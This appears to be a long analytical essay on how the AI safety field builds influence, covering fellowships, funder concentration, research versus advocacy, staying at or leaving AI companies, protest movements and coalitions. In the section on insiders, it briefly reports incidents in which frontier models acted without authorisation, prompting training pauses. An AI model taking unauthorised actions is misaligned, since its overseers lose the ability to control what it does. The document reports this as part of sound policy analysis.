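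The Horizon Fellowship is the closest thing AI safety has to the conservative movement's placement network. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) describes a program that places experts in AI, biotechnology and other new technologies in federal agencies, congressional offices and Washington think tanks for up to two years. Horizon placed more than 80 fellows between 2022 and 2025 and planned to place another 35 in 2026, its largest cohort. Horizon reports that every fellow was placed and that a large majority stay in policy or public service afterwards.

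Open Philanthropy also funded think tanks, including $55 million in 2019 to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, which advises officials on AI and other technologies. Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart are publicly funded government bodies that test companies' models. Irving was the British institute's chief scientist before he led Resolution, so foundations can draw experts out of government as well as place them there.

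### The argument for field-building

The argument for spending on people before spending on laws assumes that trained people are scarce and that placing them in government, think tanks and laboratories changes what those institutions decide. It also assumes that their influence compounds, because they recruit and promote others, and that enough time remains for it to compound before the most important decisions.

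The growth figures support the claim of scarcity, but the shortage is narrower than "scarcity" suggests. In spring 2026 Coefficient Giving extended a deadline for grantmaking jobs because too few people had applied. Its staff expected each new grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and wrote that when a good candidate declined, the money often went unspent for another year. A critic who sometimes advises a smaller fund replied that at least five organisations could each use another $10 million immediately. Coefficient Giving's staff answered that such groups might be looking for other donors, waiting in the queue, or hoping to use the money in ways that fell below its standard. Others complained that thousands of capable people apply for jobs in the field and are told they are unsuitable.

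The field has enough willing people but too few whom funders trust to judge a project, manage a team or found an organisation. A course can train a junior researcher in months, but the judgement these jobs need usually comes from years of work, so the shortage is hard to relieve quickly with money.

There is less evidence that placements change decisions. Horizon's figures show that its fellows get jobs and stay in policy, but not that a committee with a fellow writes a different bill. Ash and colleagues could compare judges before and after Manne's course because judges leave a written record of every decision. A congressional aide's influence is harder to see, and an office that asks for an AI expert probably cares about AI already. Horizon could learn more by counting the hearings, questions to companies and amendments from offices that received a fellow and from similar offices that asked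 for one but did not get one. This would take a few years and would still miss advice that an aide gave in private.

Adding the same number of people each year is not enough for influence to compound. Suppose Horizon starts with 100 people in policy, adds 35 every year, and loses a tenth of the total each year. It would have about 200 after five years and could never pass 350, because at that size as many people would leave each year as arrived. If a fifth left each year, the ceiling would be 175. Influence compounds only if alumni bring in other people or rise to positions where they have more authority, and the Federalist Society achieved both.

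### How much time there is

If the whole field of 1,100 people grew at 21 percent a year, it would have about 2,850 after five years. At 30 percent, it would have about 4,080.

| Annual growth from 1,100 people in 2025 | 2028 | 2030 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21% | 1,950 | 2,850 | 7,400 |
| 30% | 2,400 | 4,080 | 15,200 |
| 40% | 3,000 | 5,900 | 31,800 |

The right-hand column illustrates the risk of extrapolation more than it forecasts growth, since few fields keep growing at a constant percentage for a decade. The analyst found that a straight line also fitted the growth in non-technical work well. If that part of the field kept adding 150 people a year, or 30 percent of its 2025 size, it would have 1,250 people in 2030. If it instead grew by 30 percent each year, it would have about 1,860.

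Earlier movements took much longer than five years to gain influence: 10 to 15 years for bioethics and about 40 for free-market economics. At those rates, counting from 2015, AI safety would reach bioethics' level of influence between 2025 and 2030 and free-market economics' level around 2055. But 2015 is an early date to count from, because the field then had 30 people and hardly any institutions to build on.

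Forecasts of advanced AI vary by more than a decade. Oehlsen thinks that AI able to transform society may arrive within a few years, and Resolution thinks the same of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Both organisations recruit by appealing to urgency, so their forecasts are not neutral. But some people who don't award grants also expect advanced AI soon. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Patel published the same month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. But he still saw about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

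If Patel is right, someone who takes an introductory course in 2027 and starts a two-year fellowship in 2028 will finish at about the time AI overtakes them. The people already in government and laboratories would matter far more than the next cohort. If Erdil's median is right, there is time for two or three generations of fellows, and some of the first generation could be running agencies by then.

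Slow investments can be worthwhile even if advanced AI is likely to arrive soon. Suppose a fellowship programme would do one unit of good if advanced AI arrived by 2030 and ten units if it arrived in 2040, while a lobbying campaign would do three units in either case. The fellowships are the better choice unless the chance of the early date is above 78 percent. These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on how useful fellows are in their first few years, which nobody has measured. If fellows achieve almost nothing early and the 2040 benefit is four units instead of ten, lobbying is better once the chance of the early date is above 25 percent.

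Coefficient Giving is hedging on when transformative AI will arrive. Claire Zabel runs a team that plans for it within a few years, while the other AI teams divide the work by subject and plan for a range of arrival dates. Oehlsen argues that organisations need calendar time to hire and plan, so a dollar today is worth more to them than a dollar in two years.

Resolution intends to use AI systems for much of the theoretical work and to spend part of its grant on computing power, so that a few researchers can do the work of many. If this succeeds, technical research could grow faster than the number of researchers. Relationships with legislators are harder to speed up, because they depend on the limited time of people such as committee chairs.

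### Research or advocacy

An argument over what the trained people should do also centres on time. The Center for AI Policy was a Washington group that lobbied for strong safety laws, including a licensing scheme in which independent auditors would evaluate the most advanced models. Over two years its staff held 406 meetings with congressional staffers and gave eight briefings that reached more than 150 of them. Three offices accepted its edits to their draft bills, including an edit that gave one safety office wider powers. The group closed in 2025 because it ran out of money.

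A former employee blames both the group and its funders. The group hired too quickly, put people in jobs that did not suit them, and lost two founding members to disagreements about direction. Several people who knew the funding world told the employee that these mistakes explained most of the group's trouble, and the employee came to give them more weight. But the employee also describes a field tilted towards research. US AI governance had at least three researchers for every advocate, and more than ten fellowships trained researchers while none trained advocates. The employee's best guess was that advocacy received about $20 million of the roughly $800 million spent on AI safety each year, but its share could have been anywhere from 1 to 15 percent because many funders do not publish political grants.

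This author's employer had lost its funding, which is a reason to criticise funders, and the author was also asking readers to donate to advocacy. But the account includes a long list of the group's own mistakes, which makes the rest of it more believable.

The group's executive director made the broader case for advocacy, arguing that safety rules are missing mainly because companies gain from releasing models early while other people bear much of the harm. In the director's view, more papers about the problem would not change those incentives, but a law could. The director also argued that researchers already know enough to support modest measures, such as requiring a company to get a second opinion from an auditor, insurer or regulator before releasing a very expensive model.

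Funders have reasons to set a high bar for advocacy. A weak research project usually wastes only its own money, but a clumsy lobbying campaign can tie an issue to one party or help pass a bad law that Congress then leaves in place for decades. Staffers have little time for AI, so a poor advocate may also use up a meeting that a better one needed. Some people in the field think advocates have already made Republicans hostile to safety measures by working with the Biden administration on its 2023 executive order on AI. The executive director agreed that the order was a mistake, because it had no Republican sponsors, but found Republican staffers open to the subject in 2025.

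American tax law also pushes money towards research. Donations to groups that mainly lobby are not tax-deductible, and many foundations and workplace giving schemes cannot support such groups at all. A low share of funding for advocacy may therefore partly reflect these rules rather than funders' opinions. Some funders refused to support the Center for AI Policy, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another large donor in the field, gave it several grants.

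Two years is too short a time to judge a lobbying group. Policy had not changed after four years on most of the issues that Baumgartner and colleagues followed, so the Center for AI Policy's failure to pass its licensing law is almost no evidence of whether it deserved more money. The funders' fear that advocacy would make AI partisan deserves some weight, but AI was going to become partisan anyway once companies and politicians began to fight over it. A stronger argument for the funders is that if only a few people can lobby well for an unfamiliar cause, a second group would have to hire them from the first. Training more advocates would ease this shortage, but it takes years, like the rest of field-building.

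Coefficient Giving has since put more effort into Washington. It recently hired Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work there.

### Inside or outside the companies

Many of the most experienced safety researchers work for the companies whose products worry them. In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, asked them to reconsider. *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026) argues that the companies' safety work is not slowing a dangerous race and sometimes conflicts with their main aim of shipping the next model. Bengio acknowledges that employees have information and resources that outsiders lack. One alternative is LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio founded to build AI that stays under human control. It needs the same researchers, and Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it.

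Some people had already left. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that Jacob Coxon thought the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure around it, without calling it fake, and thought colleagues carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger but stayed in the job. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, describes moving from Anthropic to METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Benton's reason is that voters and legislators will not act on a danger they cannot see, and a company could lose control of its systems without the public learning of it.

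The case for staying starts from the same competition. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, argues that many people in AI do not believe in the risks and do not want to slow down. If Anthropic withdrew, they would welcome having one fewer rival and would recruit some of its staff. By staying at the frontier, a company can develop cheap safety measures that its competitors may copy. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith announced a move in the opposite direction from Benton's, joining Anthropic to help design the character and values of its model Claude. Carlsmith thinks the risks are substantial and supports restraint in developing more capable AI, but decided that this job might be the most useful one available.

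Some evidence suggests that insiders can influence their employers. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies called for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development (Fortune, 2026). Partly in response, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training while they investigated incidents in which their models had acted without authorisation. The incidents alone may have been reason enough to pause, and both companies were reportedly still working on more powerful models. Still, the same call from 1,300 former employees would probably have had less effect, because the companies would no longer have needed them and could have ignored them.

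*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports former employees' claims that Anthropic at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew past 5,000 people. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers think Anthropic "is the most likely company to get everyone killed." An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company was still trying to show that an AI developer can be careful and succeed commercially. If safety staff become a smaller share of a company each year, their votes, objections and informal influence will probably matter less, so an argument for joining in 2021 may not justify staying in 2026.

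Whether to stay or leave depends more on the job than on the employer. Someone who can stop a release, or who decides what a model learns to value, has influence that no outsider can replace. A researcher whose work the company would publish anyway, or whose presence mainly reassures the public, loses less influence by leaving. Resignations also have an effect, as Coxon's did in September, but they draw attention partly because they are unusual.

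Employers outside the AI companies are now less short of money. Oehlsen thinks many people at frontier companies could do more good by starting their own projects, and Coefficient Giving has launched Project Tailwind to find and fund such founders. Resolution pays well above the norm for nonprofits and universities but does not try to match the shares that AI companies give their staff. Many Anthropic employees can't sell most of their shares until spring 2027, so more of them may leave after that.

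### Dependence on a few donors

A field with one dominant donor is exposed to that donor's mistakes, changes of mind and losses. Effective altruists, many of whom fund or work on AI safety, learned this in 2022, when the cryptocurrency company of one of their main backers, Sam Bankman-Fried, collapsed. In *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026), the head of an animal welfare charity says the movement has learned not to lean too heavily on one funder.

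AI safety has only partly followed this advice. Coefficient Giving is Resolution's sole funder for now, though Resolution intends to raise money elsewhere once it has results. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports that FAR.AI, a safety laboratory, raised money from several funders, including Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but Coefficient Giving was among the principal ones. Schmidt Sciences is a smaller alternative for universities. Ohio State University's *Event Recap* lists a $500,000 award to three of its faculty for AI safety research. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that it directed more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2025, over twice as much as the year before, and that its new name reflects this change. That sum covers all its causes, including global health. For 2026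 its staff expected about $1 billion for AI from Good Ventures alone.

A single careful donor can move quickly. A typical grant at Coefficient Giving now needs the approval of only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. But a few people then decide which strategies survive. When they doubted the Center for AI Policy, it could not turn to a dozen other foundations for money, as a conservative law firm might have done.

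Anthropic's stock market debut in November 2026 may change this. Its seven founders have said they will give away 80 percent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the opening price. One percent of that would match Coefficient Giving's AI safety budget for 2026. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expects the stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the largest charitable organisations in the world. However, the founders have not promised the money to AI safety, and Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, notes that the company's filing calls the pledge voluntary and revocable. Anthropic's valuation also fell from about $1.5 trillion at its debut towards $1 trillion within ten days, and at $1 trillion the pledge would be worth about $75 billion.

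More donors of this kind would not make the field's income much safer, because their fortunes rise and fall together. Strict rules that slowed the leading companies would probably reduce the value of the shares meant to fund the next round of advocacy. A new donor could also support alignment research generously but be reluctant to fund a campaign to require a license for the donor's own company. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic too, and he and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally, but the nonprofit's budget depends on Anthropic's success.

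Government funding, such as LawZero's, depends on elections rather than AI share prices. Small donations are the least exposed to either, and in the United States small donors can give to lobbying groups that many foundations cannot support. An organisation that depends on one large grant can reduce its risk now by keeping a year's expenses in reserve and raising part of its budget from people who own no shares in an AI company.

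## Expert advice or mass movement

An organisation that relies on small donations needs a public following, and people in AI safety disagree about whether the field should seek one. So far it has mostly used an insider strategy, in which experts advise ministers, legislative aides and company executives. Insiders can offer knowledge, draft rules and the approval of respected people, but they can threaten very little, since an adviser who publicly attacks an official may not get another meeting. In an outsider strategy, people try to influence the same decision-makers by persuading voters, and sometimes customers or workers. Outsiders can offer votes and volunteers, and can threaten to withhold them or to make a decision embarrassing. But they need large numbers of people, most of whom will have joined to support one simple demand.

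### The climate bill and the health bill

In 2009 Democrats held the presidency and both houses of Congress, and they tried to pass two large reforms. Health reform became law in March 2010. The climate bill would have set up a cap-and-trade system, which limits national carbon emissions and lets companies trade permits under the limit. It passed the House 219 to 212 in June 2009 but never reached a vote in the Senate. In *Naming the Problem*, the Harvard political scientist Theda Skocpol (2013) traced the different outcomes partly to what each reform's supporters had built beforehand.

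The climate campaign's main vehicle was the U.S. Climate Action Partnership, in which more than two dozen chief executives and the heads of large environmental groups negotiated a detailed blueprint. They expected the companies to bring Republican votes. Separate organisations ran the public campaign. Al Gore's group spent $80–100 million a year, and Clean Energy Works spent about $50 million on advertising and reportedly sent some 200 organisers to 28 states. These organisations advertised for climate action in general and left the bill to the negotiators. In a May 2009 poll, only 24 percent of respondents said they understood what "cap and trade" meant. Opponents told families that cap and trade would cost them up to $3,100 a year.

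Health reformers had Health Care for America Now, a coalition of unions, consumer groups and community groups with a plan for all fifty states. It raised $47 million over two years, including $27 million from the foundation Atlantic Philanthropies. Its members had to agree on detailed principles, and those on its steering committee had to assign two staff each. The coalition campaigned for a government-run insurance plan. In January 2010, Democrats lost their sixtieth Senate seat, and many of them wanted to give up on reform. The coalition dropped the government-run plan and had its local groups press Democratic members of Congress to pass the rest of the bill. Nobody was in a position to do the same for the climate bill a few months later.

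Skocpol also argues that the bargaining with business was lopsided. A company could help write the bill while its trade association lobbied against it. The environmental groups had committed themselves fully to a deal, so they kept making concessions.

David Roberts, who agreed with much of Skocpol's diagnosis, replied in the environmental magazine Grist that the health coalition won over no Republicans. Health reform passed because Democrats briefly had 60 senators and nearly all of them already wanted a bill. Democrats from coal and oil states would never have voted for a carbon cap, so a climate movement would have needed to be far larger than the health coalition to make a difference.

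Eric Pooley, whose book on the climate fight was one of Skocpol's sources, objected in Grist's *Why the climate bill failed* that campaigners had tried both strategies. He said they had approached unions, churches and veterans with little success, and that the opportunity after the 2008 election was too brief for years of local organising. He blamed poor execution, President Obama's choice to put health first, and the oil industry's money. By then Pooley worked for the Environmental Defense Fund, one of the groups Skocpol was criticising. Bill McKibben, who organises climate protests, called her report "insightful", according to the Columbia Journalism Review. Both responses fit a pattern Skocpol had noticed in earlier post-mortems, in which people tended to conclude that the approach they had always favoured was right.

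A comparison of two bills is weak evidence, especially when one offered families insurance and the other meant higher energy prices. The evidence that the health coalition mattered is also thin. The Washington insiders Skocpol interviewed dismissed it, and she infers its influence from where and when its local groups applied pressure. But Roberts's objection leaves part of her claim intact. Roberts accepts that the coalition's job was to keep nervous supporters moving, which was what the bill needed in early 2010. Organised voters probably do more to keep allies' support than to convert opponents. This is discouraging for AI safety, because a safety bill has few committed allies in either party.

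### The nuclear freeze

In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American arms control researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The idea was simple, and it spread through churches, town meetings and local groups. In June 1982 up to a million people rallied for disarmament in New York. Voters approved the freeze in nine of the ten states that held referendums on it that year, and around 70 percent of Americans regularly supported it in polls.

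The campaign did much worse in Congress. The House rejected a freeze resolution by two votes in August 1982 and passed a weakened, nonbinding one, 278 to 149, in May 1983. Later that month, the House voted to fund flight tests of the new MX missile. The Senate rejected the freeze in October, and the United States began deploying new missiles in Europe before the end of the year. In 1984 Ronald Reagan, who opposed the freeze, won 49 states against Walter Mondale, who supported it.

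Still, the administration changed its behaviour. It opened talks on strategic weapons in June 1982, and Reagan began saying that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf argued in *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998) that public pressure helps explain why American presidents entered such talks when they did. In 1985 Congress also limited the number of MX missiles, with votes from members who had backed the freeze. But the treaty that eliminated a whole class of missiles came in 1987, after the movement had shrunk and Mikhail Gorbachev had taken power in the Soviet Union, so the freeze deserves at most part of the credit.

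The specialists behind the 1972 missile defence treaty won a binding agreement without a mass movement, because governments had already given them access. The nuclear freeze campaigners had tens of millions of supporters but won only talks, softer rhetoric and a few budget limits. Their supporters told pollsters they wanted a freeze but voted on other issues, and the main uncertainty about public worry over AI is likewise whether it will affect how people vote. Many of today's protesters also make a similar demand, asking AI companies to pause if the others do too.

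### The radical flank effect

Movements usually have some members who are more radical than the rest. The sociologist Herbert Haines studied how such members affected moderates in the American civil rights movement, an influence now known as the radical flank effect. It can be positive, when extreme groups make moderate ones look reasonable or draw attention to the cause, or negative, when the public blames the whole movement for what the extremists do. In *Black Radicalization and the Funding of Civil Rights* (1984), Haines found that outside donations to moderate groups rose as militant ones grew in the 1960s. But the moderates were also winning famous victories in those years, and those alone may have attracted donors.

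Experiments can separate the two explanations. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 participants in total, one about animal rights and one about climate. Everyone read the same description of a moderate group, but the movement's other faction had either radical or moderate tactics and either a radical or moderate agenda. Participants supported the moderate group more when the other faction used radical tactics such as destroying property, but a radical agenda alone did not have this effect. The moderates seemed less extreme by contrast, so participants identified with them more.

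In *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found across six experiments that radical tactics such as blocking roads reduced support for the movement that used them.

In November 2022, members of Just Stop Oil, a British group that wanted an end to new oil and gas licences, climbed gantries over the M25, the motorway around London, and stopped traffic for several days. *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) reports surveys of the same 1,415 people before and after the protest. Support for Friends of the Earth, a long-established moderate group, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 percent. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to identify more with Friends of the Earth. About two thirds of Britons disliked Just Stop Oil.

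A gain of 2.6 points is small, and the study had no comparison group, since nearly everyone in Britain had heard of the blockades. The annual UN climate conference opened that same week and could have raised support for environmental groups on its own. The link with awareness is better evidence, though people who pay more attention to the news may respond more to both the conference and the blockades. Two of the researchers belonged to Social Change Lab, which studies protest and is broadly sympathetic to it.

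Violence seems to have larger effects, and in the other direction. Jordi Muñoz and Eva Anduiza's *'If a fight starts, watch the crowd'* (2019) uses a national survey that was under way when riots broke out in Barcelona in 2016. People interviewed after the riots were about 12 points less likely to support 15-M, an anti-austerity protest movement, than people interviewed before. Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020) studies the unrest that followed the murder of Martin Luther King in April 1968, using rainfall, which kept people off the streets in some places by chance, to estimate that violent protest moved between 1.5 and 7.9 percent of white voters towards the Republicans.

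These studies suggest that disruptive but peaceful groups may help moderates a little, and that violent ones can harm them a lot. None of the studies fits AI well. Most Britons already knew of Friends of the Earth, and participants in the online experiments read about both factions at once, so they could compare moderates with radicals. Someone who first hears of AI safety from a news report about a blockade has no moderate group to compare with, and may associate the whole subject with the blockade. The studies also measure ordinary people's opinions, while insiders depend on a few hundred officials whose reactions nobody has tested.

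### Who has protested about AI

The best-known protest group is PauseAI, which began in the Netherlands in 2023 and has branches in several countries. It wants governments to halt the development of the most powerful AI until researchers know how to make it safe, and it forbids its members to break the law. Stop AI, based in the San Francisco area, has used civil disobedience, including blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes how a handful of activists in California, Britain and India went on hunger strike in 2025, some outside the offices of AI companies. Michael Trazzi, who fasted for a week outside Google DeepMind in London, had found a one-day protest too easy to ignore.

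Trazzi then organised Stop the AI Race, a march in San Francisco in March 2026 that drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. A rally under the same name in September attracted about two dozen, according to *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026). Public attention to AI risk surged that month.

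People outside AI safety have organised protests too. Climate activists, civil rights leaders and national unions founded Irreplaceable in August 2026. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) reports that the group organised a walkout on 20 October across 50 American cities and campuses, though only about two dozen people came to OpenAI's office. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 18 partner organisations, including the Sunrise Movement, the Women's March, National Nurses United and Stop the AI Race.

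PauseAI marched to Downing Street in London on 21 November. Ciudad CCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA* put the crowd at nearly a thousand, while Anadolu Agency's *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi* (2026) put it in the hundreds. Two weeks later, the climate group Extinction Rebellion and a newer group, Pull The Plug, brought out hundreds more (Mills, *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, 2026). The sign-up page for that march, Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, lists misinformation, surveillance, copyright theft and environmental damage as concerns, but does not mention extinction or loss of control.

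Even the highest of these counts is about a thousandth of the crowd in New York in 1982. But the nuclear freeze movement drew on fear of a weapon that two governments had been building for over thirty years, while most people had used a chatbot for less than four years.

### The case against a movement

Anton Leicht's *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025) argued that a popular movement would do AI safety more harm than good. Much of the argument is that such a movement would be hard to control. Useful AI policy changes quickly as the technology does. A movement built around a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, would already have had an unworkable demand. Experts can drop a proposal quickly, but members who marched for it will see that as betrayal. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone could count the deaths,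 but the risk of an AI catastrophe can't be counted that way. Leicht therefore expects other grievances, such as jobs, the environment or dislike of technology companies, to take over the movement.

Leicht also thinks a movement would undermine existing support. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws. Leicht credits this to senators' belief that the opposition was genuine, and says the same phone calls would have been dismissed if AI safety donors had paid for the organising. Officials in the Trump administration were already watching where AI safety money went. A movement's worst moments would also reflect on everyone in the field. Leicht accepts that radical groups can help moderates, but only when people see the two as clearly separate, which is unlikely when they share funders.

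Some of this has happened. In *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*, the conservative blogger Leslie Eastman (2026) alleged that the September protests were fake. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over an alleged threat from an activist whom reports linked to Stop AI, and both Stop AI and PauseAI condemned violence. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over the previous couple of years. PauseAI condemned the attack "unequivocally". Even if a group forbids its members to break the law, people who would break it can still join its public chat server.

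### The case for one

Leicht made the strongest argument on the other side in an earlier essay, *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, which explained why expert advice worked so well in 2023 and had stopped working by 2025. In 2023 politicians knew that they didn't understand AI and welcomed anyone who could explain it. Repeated meetings with safety advocates helped to persuade the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, to found the AI Safety Institute and host the Bletchley summit. Two years later politicians had formed opinions, and an aide could find out in one search which side an expert had taken in the last fight over regulation. The public favoured safety rules in polls but ranked other issues far higher, and neither party had adopted the issue. Safety advocates could still brief senators but had nothing to offer them in exchange for a difficult vote.

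Supporters of a movement conclude that only organised voters can fill this gap. Alex McCoy, who works on the left-wing side of the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that Congress will legislate on AI one way or another and that whoever is organised will shape the result. Activists also point to California's SB 1047, a fairly modest safety bill that AI companies fought and the governor vetoed in 2024. They reason that moderation achieves little if industry resists even a bill designed to be acceptable.

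McCoy would begin with jobs, surveillance and children, because these bring people to protests, and treat extinction as the extreme case of the same problem of unaccountable power. Leicht would call this capture. They disagree partly about goals, since a movement that drifts towards labour issues still serves someone who mainly wants limits on AI companies, but may completely fail someone who mainly fears losing control of AI.

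The weak point in the case for a mass movement is the time it takes. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, is encouraged by the British campaign against the slave trade, but Transformer notes that the campaign took twenty years to get its first major act through Parliament. The climate campaigners of 2009 decided they could not build a movement before their opportunity passed, a choice Pooley still defends.

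### What would count as evidence

If Leicht is right, then within a year or two officials who refuse to meet safety groups should start citing the protests as a reason, and protesters' demands should move away from severe risks. Bills that pass after large protests should contain plenty about data centres or chatbots for children and little about testing dangerous models. If McCoy is right, legislators from districts with active local groups should vote for safety rules more often than similar legislators from other districts, and provisions that experts had failed to win should begin to pass. The size of marches would not settle the question, because Leicht expects a movement to grow and still be harmful, and supporters regard the early turnout as a starting point.

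There is a little evidence about drift from the autumn of 2026. The broad protests put water use and copyright next to the danger of superintelligence, or in place of it. But Irreplaceable's founders came from climate, civil rights and union groups, and Pull The Plug describes its own as a few ordinary people worried about AI, so neither is a group that AI safety organisations founded and then lost control of. Leicht was advising AI safety funders and organisations, and other people have since started protest groups. The remaining question is how closely safety groups should associate with them.

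### Rivals or a division of labour

The two strategies conflict when one organisation tries to do both. A group that asks an aide for a quiet amendment while also blockading a laboratory will probably fail at both. The strategies can help each other when separate organisations pursue them, but the historical cases suggest that this requires conditions that are hard to meet.

The organisations have to be separate in fact as well as in name. If Coefficient Giving paid for both the think tank and the march, an opponent could show it from a list of grants, and the contrast that helped Friends of the Earth would disappear. PauseAI and similar groups are therefore better off raising money from their own members, even if that keeps them smaller.

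Separating negotiators from public campaigners isn't enough. The climate campaign clearly separated them, and it failed partly because the campaigners' supporters had no reason to defend the details. The health coalition was also separate from the negotiators, but it shared their basic plan, asked for a little more, and accepted less at the end. It was not a radical flank, and a group that refuses every bill short of a pause cannot do the same job. AI safety has experts who draft bills and protesters who demand a halt, but almost no group in between with members in the districts of the legislators who decide.

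As an alternative, Leicht recommends small organisations that each speak for a real constituency on an issue it cares about. Leicht's example is Encode, a youth group that has worked on laws against AI-generated sexual images of children. Such groups are harder to dismiss as fake and harder to take over. But a youth group that campaigns for a law on images has no obvious reason to stay in the coalition when the vote is on testing frontier models, and a coalition of convenience would end at that point.

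## Choosing allies

A group that wants a law on testing frontier models has too few voters behind it to pass one without partners. The most useful partners may be groups that have never worried about losing control of AI. Political scientists have tried to measure how much such partners help.

### When diverse coalitions win

Legislators can't easily tell how much support a proposal has. If six environmental charities endorse a clean-water bill, a committee chair learns almost nothing, because those charities endorse every clean-water bill. If a farmers' association joins them, the chair learns that a likely opponent won't fight the bill. The farmers probably also know legislators the charities have never met.

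In *Strange Bedfellows* (2017), Robin Phinney studied groups that lobbied for poor Americans during the fights over welfare reform. These groups had little money and represented people who vote less than average, but Phinney argues that they could partly make up for this by working with organisations unlike themselves. Geoffrey Lorenz tested a similar idea in *Prioritized Interests* (2020), using thousands of bills introduced in Congress between 2005 and 2014, and found that committees were more likely to take up a bill when its supporters came from many different industries and causes. The number of supporters and their campaign donations did not have the same effect. Federal agencies must invite public comments before they issue most rules. Maraam Dwidar compared comments signed by several organisations with the rules that followed and found that diverse coalitions had more influence.

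Wiebke Marie Junk's *When Diversity Works* (2019) is the most useful of these studies for a strategist because it examines when diversity helps. It covers lobbying on 50 policy issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Coalitions that combined business with citizen groups did better on issues that attracted a lot of attention, while coalitions of similar groups did better on obscure ones. This is probably because politicians need to show broad support for a decision that voters are watching. On an obscure technical matter, they probably mostly want a clear answer, which a mixed coalition takes longer to give.

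None of these studies is an experiment. A proposal's popularity attracts all kinds of supporters, and a popular proposal might have passed without a coalition. Lorenz's finding on donations makes it less likely that diverse coalitions succeed simply because they bring more money, but it does not rule out popularity as the explanation.

Diverse coalitions also have to take positions that every member can sign. More than a hundred organisations can quickly agree that Congress should not override state AI laws, but they would find it much harder to agree on who should test a model and whether an official may stop its release. Work by Susan Webb Yackee and David Nelson suggests that coalitions influence agencies more when their members agree. A coalition that adds members by saying less may therefore lose some of the influence they bring.

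Junk's result implies that allies helped AI safety less in 2023, when few voters followed the subject, than they do now. But a bill about AI can be well known while few people notice its clauses on testing, so a broad coalition may help to pass the bill without helping those clauses.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

In a 1983 article, the economist Bruce Yandle, who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, described how groups with different motives can be allies without ever meeting. His example was the ban on Sunday alcohol sales in some southern states. Baptists supported the ban on moral grounds, which gave politicians a reason they could state in public. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, had a financial interest in keeping the ban because their legal competitors had to close.

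Yandle's theory also predicts that these coalitions go wrong because the moral side cares about the principle and relaxes once the law passes, while the commercial side keeps working on the details. In 1977, for example, Congress amended the Clean Air Act in a way that led regulators to require new coal plants to clean their exhaust gases, even if they burned low-sulphur coal. Environmentalists wanted cleaner air, while eastern producers of high-sulphur coal wanted to stop power companies from switching to cleaner western coal. The rule removed much of the reason to switch.

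In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen applied the idea to AI, calling sincere safety advocates the Baptists and the company executives who asked for regulation the bootleggers. This argument is usually about fixed costs. Suppose an audit costs $5 million. That is 0.5 percent of the cost of a billion-dollar training run but half the cost of a $10 million one, so a law that applied to both would favour the larger company.

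Recent bills mostly avoid this problem by exempting smaller developers. The July 2026 bill that became the main House proposal covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A start-up below that threshold would pay nothing for audits, but a company trying to catch up with the leaders would have to pay once it crossed the threshold.

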